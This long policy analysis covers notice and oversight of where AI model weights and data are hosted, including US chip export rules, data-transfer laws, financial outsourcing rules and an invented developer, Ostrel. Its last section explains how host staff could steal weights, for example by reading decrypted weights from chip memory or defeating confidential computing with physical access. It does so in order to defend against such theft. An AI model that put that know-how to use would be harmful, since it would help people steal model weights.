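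Hosts that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applying by that date isn't enough. Hosts that miss it may "face future export restrictions", which is a vague penalty. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

### Customer checks

A chip seller can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking questions, because "knowledge" under US export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable. The seller has to get information from the foreign data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, Commerce presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt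 before shipping.

The checks extend to the customer's own customers. According to the rule's preamble, a licence may be necessary when a data centre serves a permitted company that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Suppose Ostrel runs its model at a host in Ireland and sells access to a large Chinese retailer. The host might need to know how much computing power serves the retailer, and it may well ask Ostrel for a customer list. Ostrel would report nothing to Commerce. The government could learn about the arrangement only through the host or its chip supplier, and only because the retailer is Chinese.

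These checks do little to protect Ostrel's weights, because they concern who benefits from the chips. A host with no Chinese customers would pass despite poor security, and one with a large Chinese customer would need a licence even if its security were excellent.

### Five countries with extra licensing

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the end customer is. Commerce chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. It can add other countries. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

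The requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to Commerce every month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review (2026). If Ostrel's new host is a US company equipping a site in Malaysia, it can receive chips without a licence under this part of the rule, but it still needs one if it will rent more than 12 million TPP to a covered Chinese customer. If the host belongs to a Singaporean group, its supplier needs a licence for every shipment.

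Over time, the monthly reports should give Commerce a fairly good list of new AI hardware that US companies use in these five countries. That is the closest thing to a register of hosts in current US export rules. The list covers only hardware, so Commerce couldn't tell from it whether a given rack held Ostrel's weights, another developer's weights or none. Malaysia may soon have its own list. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

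### Hidden owners

A licence rule based on headquarters gives companies a reason to restructure on paper. A Chinese company could sell its Singapore subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep control through loans, contracts or the choice of managers. The subsidiary's ultimate parent would then formally be outside China. The preamble mentions restructurings and spin-offs as a reason for checking control as well as ownership. But the rule leaves a gap when a host discovers that someone in China controls a customer whose headquarters and parent are both elsewhere. Holland & Knight think Commerce is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. The licence requirement has no wording to that effect, so a host in this position would probably have to ask Commerce.

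The US government wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special entity list, according to *The Vanguard USA*, which was relaying a TechCrunch report. Such lists generally restrict what US suppliers may sell to a company. The report is thin evidence, and it doesn't establish who owns Megaspeed or that the company broke any rule. If the report is right, though, the ordinary checks on buyers had not settled officials' serious concerns about an established buyer of US chips.

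A developer choosing a host also has trouble finding out who ultimately owns it, and has fewer tools for doing so. Ostrel can read a GPU cloud's company filings, but it can't compel the cloud's shareholders to say whom they represent. A notice that gave only the host's name and address wouldn't help an overseer much. It would also need to name the host's ultimate owners, and someone would have to verify that information.

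### Does Commerce have the authority?

For years, Commerce held that renting out computing power was not an export. It issued an opinion saying so in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the customer receives no goods, software or technology, only the results of a calculation. Commerce also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale see that support as a weakness in Commerce's position, since an agency that already had the power would have had less reason to ask for it.

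Commerce can answer that it is regulating the chips and not the service. US export rules have long applied to American goods abroad and restricted their use, for example in weapons programmes. On this view, a data centre that rents H100s to a Chinese company is putting a controlled item to a forbidden use. This argument seems fairly strong for chips shipped after the rule took effect, because the licence requirement applies to the shipment. It is weaker for chips that a host already owned and, as far as it had been told, was renting out lawfully. In that case, the host is only continuing a service that Commerce used to say it didn't regulate.

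The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for advanced chips destined "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the listed countries. Commerce now maintains that "for" always included shipments made on such a company's behalf, including chips for a data centre where the company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

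On this reading, the 2023 requirement applies to different arrangements from the new one. The table is based on the assumption that a Chinese company was already lined up as a customer when the chips were shipped to a data centre outside China.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Computing power rented | Licence under the 2026 control? | Licence under the 2023 control, as Commerce reads it? |
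|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 9.5 million TPP | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 63.3 million TPP | Yes | No |

The wording partly supports Commerce, since "for an entity" reads more broadly than "to an entity". Commerce also warned the public in May 2025 about letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of companies from the listed countries. But that guidance was about where the company is, and a subsidiary that receives chips is different from a customer that only logs in to them.

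The objection is that companies lacked fair warning. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented computing power, the earlier opinions suggested it wasn't covered, and a large industry grew up in Southeast Asia on that understanding. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". That seems about right, and perhaps a little generous to Commerce. Courts may not settle this soon, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. The first real test could come when Commerce tries to penalise a company for something it did in 2024.

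### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The remote-access rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made such a customer visible. The proposal would have applied to US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and, through them, to their foreign resellers.

The proposal would have required cloud companies to identify each foreign customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), verify those identities and certify to Commerce every year that they had a programme for doing so. They would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in training a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. Each report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the company learning its purpose, and would have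 covered the customer's identity, the estimated size and dates of the training run, and security practices. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict or ban accounts in some cases.

The host would have had to give this notice after the fact. It would have helped Commerce find foreign developers, but Commerce would have learned nothing about Ostrel, because Ostrel is American. Storing a finished model wouldn't have triggered a training report either. Some scholars have proposed a wider role for cloud companies as informants, discussed later under the uses of advance notice.

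Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until April 2024 and doesn't appear to have issued a final one. The identification duty is based on an executive order that Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still finalize that part fairly easily. The training reports were based on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has revoked, so Commerce would need another legal basis to require them.

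### Data leaving China

China requires prior approval for some data transfers. Before a company sends certain data abroad, it has to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Giving someone abroad remote access to data stored in China also counts as sending it abroad. The rules date from 2022, and the regulator relaxed them in March 2024.

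For most companies, what they owe depends on how many people's data they send abroad in a calendar year. Take a Shanghai developer that wants to keep its users' conversations with a host in Singapore:

- For fewer than 100,000 people, with no sensitive information, it can generally go ahead without filing anything.
- For 100,000 to 1 million people, or for sensitive information on fewer than 10,000, it must sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient and file it within ten working days of its taking effect, or get a certification.
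- For more than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more, it must pass the assessment before it sends the data.

People often discuss their health or money with chatbots, and such information counts as sensitive, so a popular service would probably reach the last category quickly. The assessment is also compulsory for "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. Companies must treat data as important only if the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

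The developer assesses the risks itself, then files the assessment together with its contract with the recipient. The contract must specify where and for how long the recipient will store the data, and restrict the recipient from passing it on. The regulator normally has 45 working days, about nine weeks, after accepting the file to review it, but can take longer in complicated cases. Approval lasts three years. The developer must apply again if the purpose of the transfer changes, or if a change in who controls the recipient affects the security of the data.

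This gives the regulator, before the data move, most of what an overseer would want to know about a host: its name, its location, and the terms on onward transfer and later changes of control. But the assessment covers the data, not the model trained on them. Chinese developers such as Moonshot publish the weights of some of their leading models for anyone to download, while sending the user conversations used to train a model to a server in Singapore could require nine weeks of review.

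### US limits on vendors

The US Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give six countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) or "covered persons" access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. Covered persons include companies in which those countries or other covered persons own at least 50 percent.

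The rule bans some deals outright, such as selling bulk data to a covered person. It allows vendor agreements, which expressly include cloud computing agreements, if the US company meets security requirements set by the government's cybersecurity agency. The bulk thresholds vary by type of data and include health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, and identifiers such as names linked to email addresses or device numbers for more than 100,000. The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or had names removed, although encryption can help meet the security requirements.

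Suppose Ostrel wants to send 50,000 users' conversations about their health to a labelling company whose majority owner is Chinese. It can do so without notifying the Justice Department or waiting for consent, but only if the labelling company can't see the covered data in a usable form. Labellers usually need to read the conversations, so in practice Ostrel would pick another vendor or apply for a licence to depart from the rule. It could more easily use the same company to store encrypted files, with Ostrel keeping the keys.

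The government mostly learns about these agreements afterwards, if at all. Companies that use the vendor exception must have yearly audits and keep records for ten years. They must file a yearly report with the Justice Department only if the agreement involves cloud computing and at least 25 percent of the US company belongs to a country of concern or covered persons. Ostrel has no such owners, so it would keep its records but not file the yearly report.

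The rule could occasionally apply to the model as well as the data. In one of its examples, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce that data. If the company knew or should have known this, selling covered persons access to the chatbot is a banned data transfer. By the same logic, giving such a model's weights to a host that is a covered person would be at least as risky, since the host could query the model without limits. This depends on the model having memorised sensitive data, so a developer that had filtered its training data well might be unaffected.

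Evaluation logs will usually fall outside both the Chinese and the US data rules because testers write most of the prompts, so the logs contain few real people's details. A transcript in which a model gives detailed help with a pathogen may be much more dangerous than a list of 100,000 email addresses, but neither system would ordinarily require Ostrel to get approval before storing it with a foreign host. China's rules might cover some transcripts if the authorities designated them as important data. In the US, the general export rules could apply if a transcript contained controlled technical information, and Ostrel would have to review its logs closely to find it.

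## How do other regulated fields handle notice of outside hosting?

Banks, stockbrokers and tax agencies have kept sensitive records on other companies' computers for decades. Their regulators have tried most of the duties an AI overseer might consider, and most now require notice of outside hosting but not approval. The main exception is the US tax agency, which controls the data and can stop sending it to anyone who stores it badly.

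The table compares rules that are in force or have a start date. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on technology risk in finance and has applied since January 2025. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for vetting cloud services before federal agencies use them.

| Rules | Trigger | Timing | Content | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms (DORA) | A planned technology contract for a critical function, or a function that becomes critical | "Timely" notice, plus a yearly register | National regulators decide for the notice; the register covers every technology contract | No approval, but normal supervisory powers apply |
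| Luxembourg's version | Same | Three months before the arrangement takes effect, or one month for some local suppliers | The regulator's own form | A late notice counts as no notice |
| UK, from March 2027 | A new or significantly changed material arrangement | Beforehand, with no fixed period, plus a yearly register | A standard form with some optional fields | Usually none |
| Australia (CPS 230) | A new or materially changed agreement for a critical operation | Within 20 business days afterwards, but beforehand for material offshoring | The agreement, plus a yearly register of material suppliers | No approval, but the regulator can order a firm to treat a supplier as material |
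| US banks | A contract for bank services | Within 30 days after signing or the start of work, whichever is first | That the relationship exists | Can examine the supplier's work |
| US tax data in a cloud | Moving the data to the cloud | 45 days before | Every data centre, encryption, FedRAMP status | Reviews the plan and may refuse it |
| US tax data with a subcontractor | A contractor passing the data on | 45 days before | Subcontractor's name, address, data and work | Must approve first |
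| FedRAMP's 2025 rules | A "transformative" change, such as a new underlying host | 30 business days before, then 10 | Initial and final plans | No approval for most changes |

### The European banking rules

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must tell its regulator about some planned hosting contracts. *Article 28 General principles* (European Union, 2022) limits this duty to technology that supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm or interrupt its services. The bank must also keep a register of all its technology contracts and produce it on request. According to the EU's banking authority, EBA (2025), submitting the register each year generally covers the yearly report on new contracts, but the bank must still separately report a planned contract that supports a critical or important function.

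A bank must also notify its regulator when an existing function becomes critical. An AI developer might hire a host to store old test logs, then put model weights there a year later under the same contract. A rule that applied only to new contracts would not cover that change.

DORA doesn't define "timely", so national regulators fill in the details. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, requires at least three months' notice, or one month if the supplier belongs to a class of local support firms that the CSSF supervises (CSSF, 2025). In *Definition of “ICT services” under DORA* (2025), the CSSF asks firms to file as early as possible. It doesn't approve the plan, but it can step in if the plan breaks the rules. Luxembourg's largest banks are outside this procedure because the European Central Bank supervises them directly.

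Spain's securities regulator, CNMV, takes the same notice by email. In February 2026 someone asked the European authorities whether a firm should send a complete new register or only the rows that had changed. They rejected the question, according to *3506* (2026), a page from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. A financial group with firms in several countries may therefore have to send much the same information at different times and in different forms. US states could easily create the same problem for AI developers if each required its own notice of hosts.

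DORA also requires a firm's hosting contract to let the firm end it if the arrangement prevents its regulator from supervising it effectively. For critical functions, the firm needs a tested plan for moving its data elsewhere without interrupting its business. A regulator can much more realistically tell a bank to leave a host if the bank already has such a plan.

Luxembourg also requires a firm whose accounting system is abroad to make a secure, readable backup of its accounts at the end of each day. The firm must keep the backup on its own premises in Luxembourg, or elsewhere in the European Economic Area with another company in its group or a supplier other than the accounting host. If the host fails or cuts the firm off, the firm can still draw up a balance sheet. A similar rule would suit AI developers, who could keep a second copy of their safety test logs in the same way.

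### Britain, Australia and the United States

British banks and insurers already notify regulators of material outsourcing under general duties. More specific rules start on 18 March 2027 under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026). Firms will have to give notice before they enter or significantly change any material arrangement with an outside supplier, even one that doesn't count as outsourcing. In *PS26/2* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority sets matching rules for the firms it regulates, and both regulators take the notices through one online system.

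The Prudential Regulation Authority stresses that notification is "not an approval process". It will probably reply only if it wants more information or a change to the plan. When firms asked how long it would take to review a notice, it declined to set a period because the system is new to everyone. Firms need only file early enough for the regulator to follow up. A firm that hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the regulator is content or hasn't read the notice yet.

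Firms also said they might not have all the details when they file. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore made some fields in the notice optional, and it can get fuller answers from the yearly register. Any advance notice involves this trade-off, because the earlier a firm files, the less it knows. The regulator also lets firms judge which arrangements are material. Banks have some reason to be careful, because they deal with the same supervisors for years, but an AI developer under a new and thinly staffed overseer might more readily decide that an arrangement isn't material.

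Australia's standard, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025 and sets the notice deadline partly by location. A financial firm must notify the regulator, APRA, within 20 business days after it signs or materially changes an agreement for a critical operation, but it must give notice of a material offshoring arrangement before entering it. The yearly register was first due on 1 October 2025, according to Bright Law's *Material service provider register template*. In APRA's template, firms list which critical operation each supplier supports and which further suppliers that supplier relies on.

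The Australian rules have been a burden for suppliers as well as banks. AFMA, a financial industry body, complained in 2026 that firms regulated by APRA had sent some of its members questionnaires with several hundred questions each, and that some suppliers can't legally provide the information. AFMA has an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint seems believable. APRA's *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* has since freed firms from certain contract requirements for some suppliers, while keeping the rest of the standard.

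The Bank Service Company Act, as reproduced on the US government's publishing site, govinfo, requires a bank to notify its regulator only that "the service relationship" exists. The bank must do so within 30 days of the contract or the start of the work, whichever comes first. Congress introduced this duty in 1978, according to govinfo's amendment notes. Although the notice can be brief, the regulator can regulate and examine the supplier's work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises.

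Using that power on a large cloud company may be harder than the wording suggests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia that April. Amazon's staff escorted them and let them read some documents on company laptops, but didn't let them take anything away.

### US tax data

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shares tax records with state tax departments, child support offices and other public bodies. Its Publication 1075 sets the security rules they must follow. An agency has to notify the IRS at least 45 days before it puts any of these records in a cloud.

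The notice is much more detailed than anything the frontier AI laws require. The IRS wants a complete list of data centres that will receive, process or store the records, including backup sites, all of which must be under US jurisdiction. The notifying agency has to explain how encryption will keep the cloud company's employees from accessing the records, and it must control the encryption keys. The service needs FedRAMP authorisation, and the contract has to let IRS inspectors into the supplier's premises on 24 hours' notice.

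IRS documents differ on whether agencies need only notify the IRS of cloud use or need its approval. The IRS's *11.3.36 Safeguard Review Program* (2025), a manual for its staff, asks for notification of cloud use but requires approval before a contractor passes records to a subcontractor. The IRS's *Office Hours* (2021), a set of answers to agencies, calls the cloud notice "a request for permission". The difference may not matter much in practice, because the IRS can withhold tax records from an agency with poor safeguards, so few agencies would go ahead over its objection.

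The manual sets target times for handling each notice, though actual reviews may take longer. Staff open a case within three business days and have ten days after assignment to check that the notice is complete. If something is missing, the agency has five business days to supply it. A technical specialist reviews the security of a cloud plan within 20 days of receipt, and the office aims to finish within 30, which leaves about 15 days to fix problems before the records move.

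Agencies may still commit to a cloud company before the IRS answers. In 2021, one agency asked why it needed a service agreement with a cloud company before it received permission. The IRS replied that the agreement shows what the company has promised to do. The rule for ordinary contractors is stricter, since the IRS's *45-day notifications* calls for notice 45 days before the agency signs. That notice must name each subcontractor with access to the records, and a new subcontractor requires a new notice.

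The IRS definition of a cloud would work poorly in an AI law. A service has to meet seven criteria, including shared hardware, automatic scaling and payment by usage. An agency that rents only rack space, power and cooling, and keeps full control of its own machines, doesn't have to give notice of cloud use. A large AI developer that leases a whole building of machines reserved for itself could fail several of the criteria, even though another company owns the machines. An AI law would therefore have to define an outside host by who can access the material.

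### FedRAMP and government contracts

FedRAMP used to require cloud companies to get the responsible agency's approval before making a significant change. The company filed a request, usually with an independent assessor's work attached. In 2025 FedRAMP published rules that replace most of these requests with notices.

FedRAMP's new rules sort changes by their likely effect. Routine maintenance needs no notice. The company must report an "adaptive" change, such as a moderate update to an existing feature, within 10 business days after finishing it. For a "transformative" change, the company must give notice of its initial plans 30 business days ahead and its final plans 10 business days ahead, then file reports once the work is complete. Examples of transformative changes include replacing a critical outside service that handles much of the information, and moving large amounts of government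 data between data centres. Changes to the service's security category, for example from moderate to high, still need advance approval.

These rules bind an AI developer only for a service that has its own FedRAMP authorisation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was seeking one for ChatGPT Enterprise. When an agency uses a model through Amazon's or Google's authorised government cloud, the cloud company normally has to give the notice. In either case, the rules protect the government's data inside the authorised service but don't cover the developer's other copies of the same weights or the machines on which it trains the next model.

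Procurement rules require less disclosure. Bidders for US defence contracts must state whether they "anticipate" using cloud services, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Urges Quick Cyber Incident Reports from Defense Contractors*. The buyer can use a yes or no answer to see which clauses may apply, but the answer doesn't identify a host.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause specifically for AI. It would have made contractors disclose the AI systems they used and take responsibility for their "service providers", the outside companies that supply or run those systems. If a consultancy used Claude in its product, this disclosure would mainly show which model the product used. Finding out where Anthropic keeps the model's weights would require disclosure further along the supply chain.

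### The notice that the SEC dropped

US stockbrokers once had to give a notice very similar to what an AI host notice would be. A 1997 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule required a broker to tell its examining authority before it kept required records in electronic storage, and to do so 90 days in advance for anything other than optical disks. The broker also had to supply a statement that the system met the SEC's requirements, which could come from the broker itself, the storage vendor or another expert.

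The SEC dropped this notice in October 2022, reasoning that electronic records had become standard and examiners no longer needed a warning that a particular broker was about to use them. The notice was about the kind of storage, and by then almost every broker would have given the same answer. A notice that an AI developer "uses an outside host" would have this problem from the start. A notice that names the host and states what it receives would stay useful for much longer.

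The SEC replaced the notice with two requirements. A broker's system must either prevent anyone from altering or erasing the records, or keep an audit trail from which examiners can recreate the original. A senior officer or an outside party with access must also promise to hand over the records if the broker doesn't.

A company that keeps records for a broker also files a written undertaking with the SEC, normally promising to let examiners inspect the records and to give them copies. Large cloud companies disliked this because they may be unable to read what their customers store. The 2022 rule therefore lets the host promise instead to assist the SEC's access and not to obstruct it, if the broker can reach its records without the host's help.

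The undertaking to provide access seems more useful than the notice it replaced, since the SEC gets a commitment directly from the hosting company. It would also be fairly easy to copy for evaluation logs. It is less suitable for model weights, because an overseer of AI developers would mostly want to keep other people out, and a commitment to provide access doesn't help with that.

### TikTok and Oracle

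The US government has spent years negotiating over Oracle's role as a host for TikTok. It worried that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, had authority over ByteDance because of an earlier acquisition. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell, and a plan to bring in Oracle as host and part-owner fell through.

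TikTok then tried to satisfy the committee without a sale. In June 2022, it said all its US traffic was going through Oracle's cloud, although it still kept backups in its own data centres. It also set up a separate US subsidiary to control access to Americans' data. In August it submitted a draft agreement under which Oracle would inspect the app's source code, and the government would have a say over the subsidiary's directors and could suspend the service if TikTok broke certain terms.

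The government never signed the draft agreement, so its powers under the draft never took effect. TikTok carried out parts of the plan anyway and said it had spent more than $2 billion, but the technical separation was incomplete. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2024 that managers sometimes told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside official channels.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless it was sold. When TikTok challenged the law in court, the Justice Department argued that the government couldn't verify compliance with the draft agreement. The source code had about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years. The courts upheld the law.

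A deal finally closed in January 2026, and a new joint venture now runs the US app. ByteDance holds just under 20 percent of the venture and Oracle holds 15 percent. Oracle also stores Americans' data and, as the venture's security partner, takes part in the security checks. Because Oracle is both host and part-owner, an overseer might reasonably want someone else to do the checking. Within days of the deal closing, a power failure at an Oracle data centre disrupted the app across the US.

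The case is a poor model for ordinary AI hosting in one way, because the government distrusted the owner and turned to the host for protection. It is still relevant to verification, because officials knew the host's name and had its cooperation but weren't convinced that they could tell where the data went.

### How accurate are the registers?

The best evidence on data quality comes from a trial that the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities ran in 2024, before DORA took effect. More than 1,000 financial firms volunteered to prepare registers of their technology contracts. The authorities ran 116 automated checks on nearly 1,000 of the registers and sent the firms feedback.

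Only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every check, and half of the rest failed fewer than five. Missing compulsory information was a common problem.

These results are better than the headline figure suggests. A register with one wrong company identifier fails the trial, but a supervisor could still use it. The firms also had limited time and were working with new templates. But because they volunteered, they were probably better prepared than average, and automated checks can't detect whether a firm left out a contract or misdescribed what a supplier does. An AI developer's list of hosts could pass such checks even if it omitted the evaluator's cloud account.

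The European Central Bank's findings show what a supervisor can do with a register. The ECB collects outsourcing registers every year from the large banks it supervises. In February 2024, years after the rules took effect, it reported that more than 10 percent of the banks' outsourcing contracts for critical functions didn't comply with them. Of those non-compliant contracts, 20 percent hadn't had a thorough risk assessment and 60 percent hadn't had an audit. So at least 6 percent of all the critical contracts were both non-compliant and unaudited.

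The banks reported this information themselves, so the real figures may well be worse. A supervisor can still use a register to decide where to look, even if it arrives long after the contracts start. Neither exercise tested whether advance notice prevents bad arrangements, because neither compared firms that had to give notice with firms that didn't.

The costs are also uncertain. Some firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that preparing for DORA had cost much more than the regulator expected its own British rules to cost, but none gave new figures that would have changed its estimate. An AI developer with a dozen hosts would have far fewer contracts to list than a large bank, so its register should be cheaper, at least if the law sets one format.

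### Which features suit AI developers?

Ostrel, the invented developer from earlier sections, plans to copy its weights to a GPU cloud on 1 March 2027. Suppose that it signed the contract on 15 December 2026 and that each of these rules applied to the move.

| Rule | Deadline for Ostrel's notice |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 1 December |
| UK | Before 15 December |
| Australia, if the host is abroad | Before 15 December |
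| US banks | 14 January |
| FedRAMP, first notice | 14 January |
| US tax data in a cloud | 15 January |
| Australia, if the host is domestic | About 15 January |

The US banking rule formally requires notice after the fact, but here it produces a notice more than six weeks before the weights move because the deadline runs from the contract. If Ostrel had signed on 25 February, the notice wouldn't have been due until 27 March, almost four weeks after the first copy. If Ostrel added a data centre under an old contract, the rule might not require a notice at all. A rule for weights should probably require notice before signing or before the first copy, whichever comes first.

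DORA's focus on critical functions would work well in an AI law, provided the law defines what is critical. Banks have to work out which of their thousands of contracts support critical functions. An AI law could name unreleased weights and the only copies of safety test records as critical, which would leave developers less room to argue about what counts.

FedRAMP's exemption for routine changes is also worth copying. A bank might change its main host once in several years, but a popular AI service may shift copies of its weights between regions as demand changes. Requiring 45 days' notice of each copy would be unworkable, and the overseer couldn't read all the notices. Notice of each new host, country or operator would be more manageable, with a register for the individual sites.

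The financial and tax rules work partly because of powers that would be hard to reproduce in AI oversight. Financial regulators license the firms that file the notices, and the IRS can cut off the tax data it supplies. New York's disclosure statement is a weak equivalent, because the penalty for operating without one is so small. An AI overseer that can't revoke a licence or withhold something developers need would have to give them some other reason to take its questions seriously.

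The harm is also different. Financial rules are mainly meant to keep services running, and a bank that leaves a failing host can usually restore its service elsewhere. Leaving a host does little for an AI developer if someone there has already copied the weights. The late deadlines in Australian and US banking rules therefore suit weights less well than accounts, and DORA's exit plans are less of a safeguard.

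A register of weight locations would be valuable to a thief. One firm raised a similar worry in Britain, where all the registers go through a single system. The Prudential Regulation Authority answered by listing the system's access controls, encryption and monitoring. The overseer of AI developers could reduce the risk by keeping only the names of hosts and countries, and inspecting the exact addresses at the developer's office.

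## Can the host's own staff reach the model weights?

Some of the host's staff probably can, at least if they have physical access to the machines and enough time alone with them. Encryption protects stored weights well, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the host controls the machine. Developers publish too little about their hosting for outsiders to tell how hard such a theft would be. The most detailed public argument about this risk concerns Anthropic, which appeared to promise in its safety policy that corporate spies couldn't easily steal its weights.

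### What encryption and logs protect

Ostrel, the invented developer from earlier sections, can encrypt its weights before copying them to the new GPU cloud and keep the key to itself. A technician there who copied the stored two-terabyte file could not use it without the key.

This changes once Ostrel starts serving users, because the decrypted weights may stay in the chips' memory for months. Anyone who can read that memory can copy the weights without the key. Ordinary software controls stop most people from reading it, but they are weaker against someone who can open the machine or who administers the software that Ostrel's software runs on.

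Keeping the key still helps, because Ostrel can refuse to release it to machines Ostrel doesn't recognise. Ostrel can also destroy the key when it leaves the host, which makes any leftover encrypted copies unreadable. If the host holds the keys, as Amazon presumably does on Bedrock, encryption mainly protects the weights from outsiders and from host employees who have no part in running the model.

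Developers also restrict who can get at the weights and how fast data can leave. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold weights. Such a limit works because weights are so large. At 10 megabits per second, copying Ostrel's two terabytes would take:

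2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

That would give a security team more than two weeks to notice.

Both controls apply only to requests and traffic that pass through systems the developer can govern. A technician at a rack doesn't have to file a request with the developer, and the host may run the network equipment through which the data leaves. To address this, Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider protections, audit logs and access approval, which in practice means that the host polices its own staff.

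Access logs have a similar weakness. Ostrel's own logs can show who asked for the key or logged in to a machine, but only the host's logs will show who entered the room, opened a rack or replaced a part. Logs don't stop a theft, and they help afterwards only if someone reads them and the thief couldn't change them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The processor keeps data encrypted in the machine's main memory and prevents the host's management software from reading it. Ostrel first asks the machine for an attestation, a description of its hardware and software that the chip signs with a secret the manufacturer built into it. Ostrel releases its key only if the description matches what it expects.

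This protects much better against administrators who work remotely, other customers on the same machine, and intruders who have taken over the host's management software. Most of a cloud company's staff never touch the machines, so it shuts out a large share of the people who might otherwise reach the weights. It doesn't protect against mistakes in Ostrel's own software, which has to handle the decrypted weights, and it depends on the chipmaker designing the hardware well and keeping its secrets safe. It also does little for the developer if the host is the one checking the attestations.

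Physical tampering is harder to prevent. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the protection on current Intel and AMD server processors and undermine the attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside the protection's scope. Newer hardware may do better, but using confidential computing isn't enough to rule out theft by someone who can open the machine.

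AWS uses a different design, the Nitro System, which is the hardware and software underneath its rented machines. AWS states that no employee, however senior, can access customers' data on it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. This is fairly strong evidence that an administrator could not log in and reach the data, but weaker evidence that a team could not reach it by taking a machine apart with a manager's permission.

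In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of "full adoption" of confidential computing across model research and development as a candidate for its most ambitious security projects, according to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets. By April it had chosen two other projects, a prototype of a highly isolated working environment and a way to check that answers come from a particular set of weights. That check could detect an altered model but not a stolen copy running elsewhere. The isolation project was supposed to include physical security controls, but Anthropic reported in October that it had not focused on them. Anthropic may well use confidential computing in some places already, since the proposed study was about adopting it everywhere.

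### RAND's security levels

In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations |

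RAND's security levels don't make clear where a host's staff belong. A single dishonest technician looks most like an SL3 attacker. A team acting on an executive's orders is closer to an SL4 attacker and also already controls the building. RAND's examples of insiders are mostly a developer's own employees, so a developer could aim for SL3 in good faith without thinking much about its host's staff.

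Most large developers have a policy on securing model weights. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 11 companies that did. Such a policy may not cover hosts, but Anthropic's was unusually detailed about which attackers it included, which made the dispute possible.

### The May 2025 change

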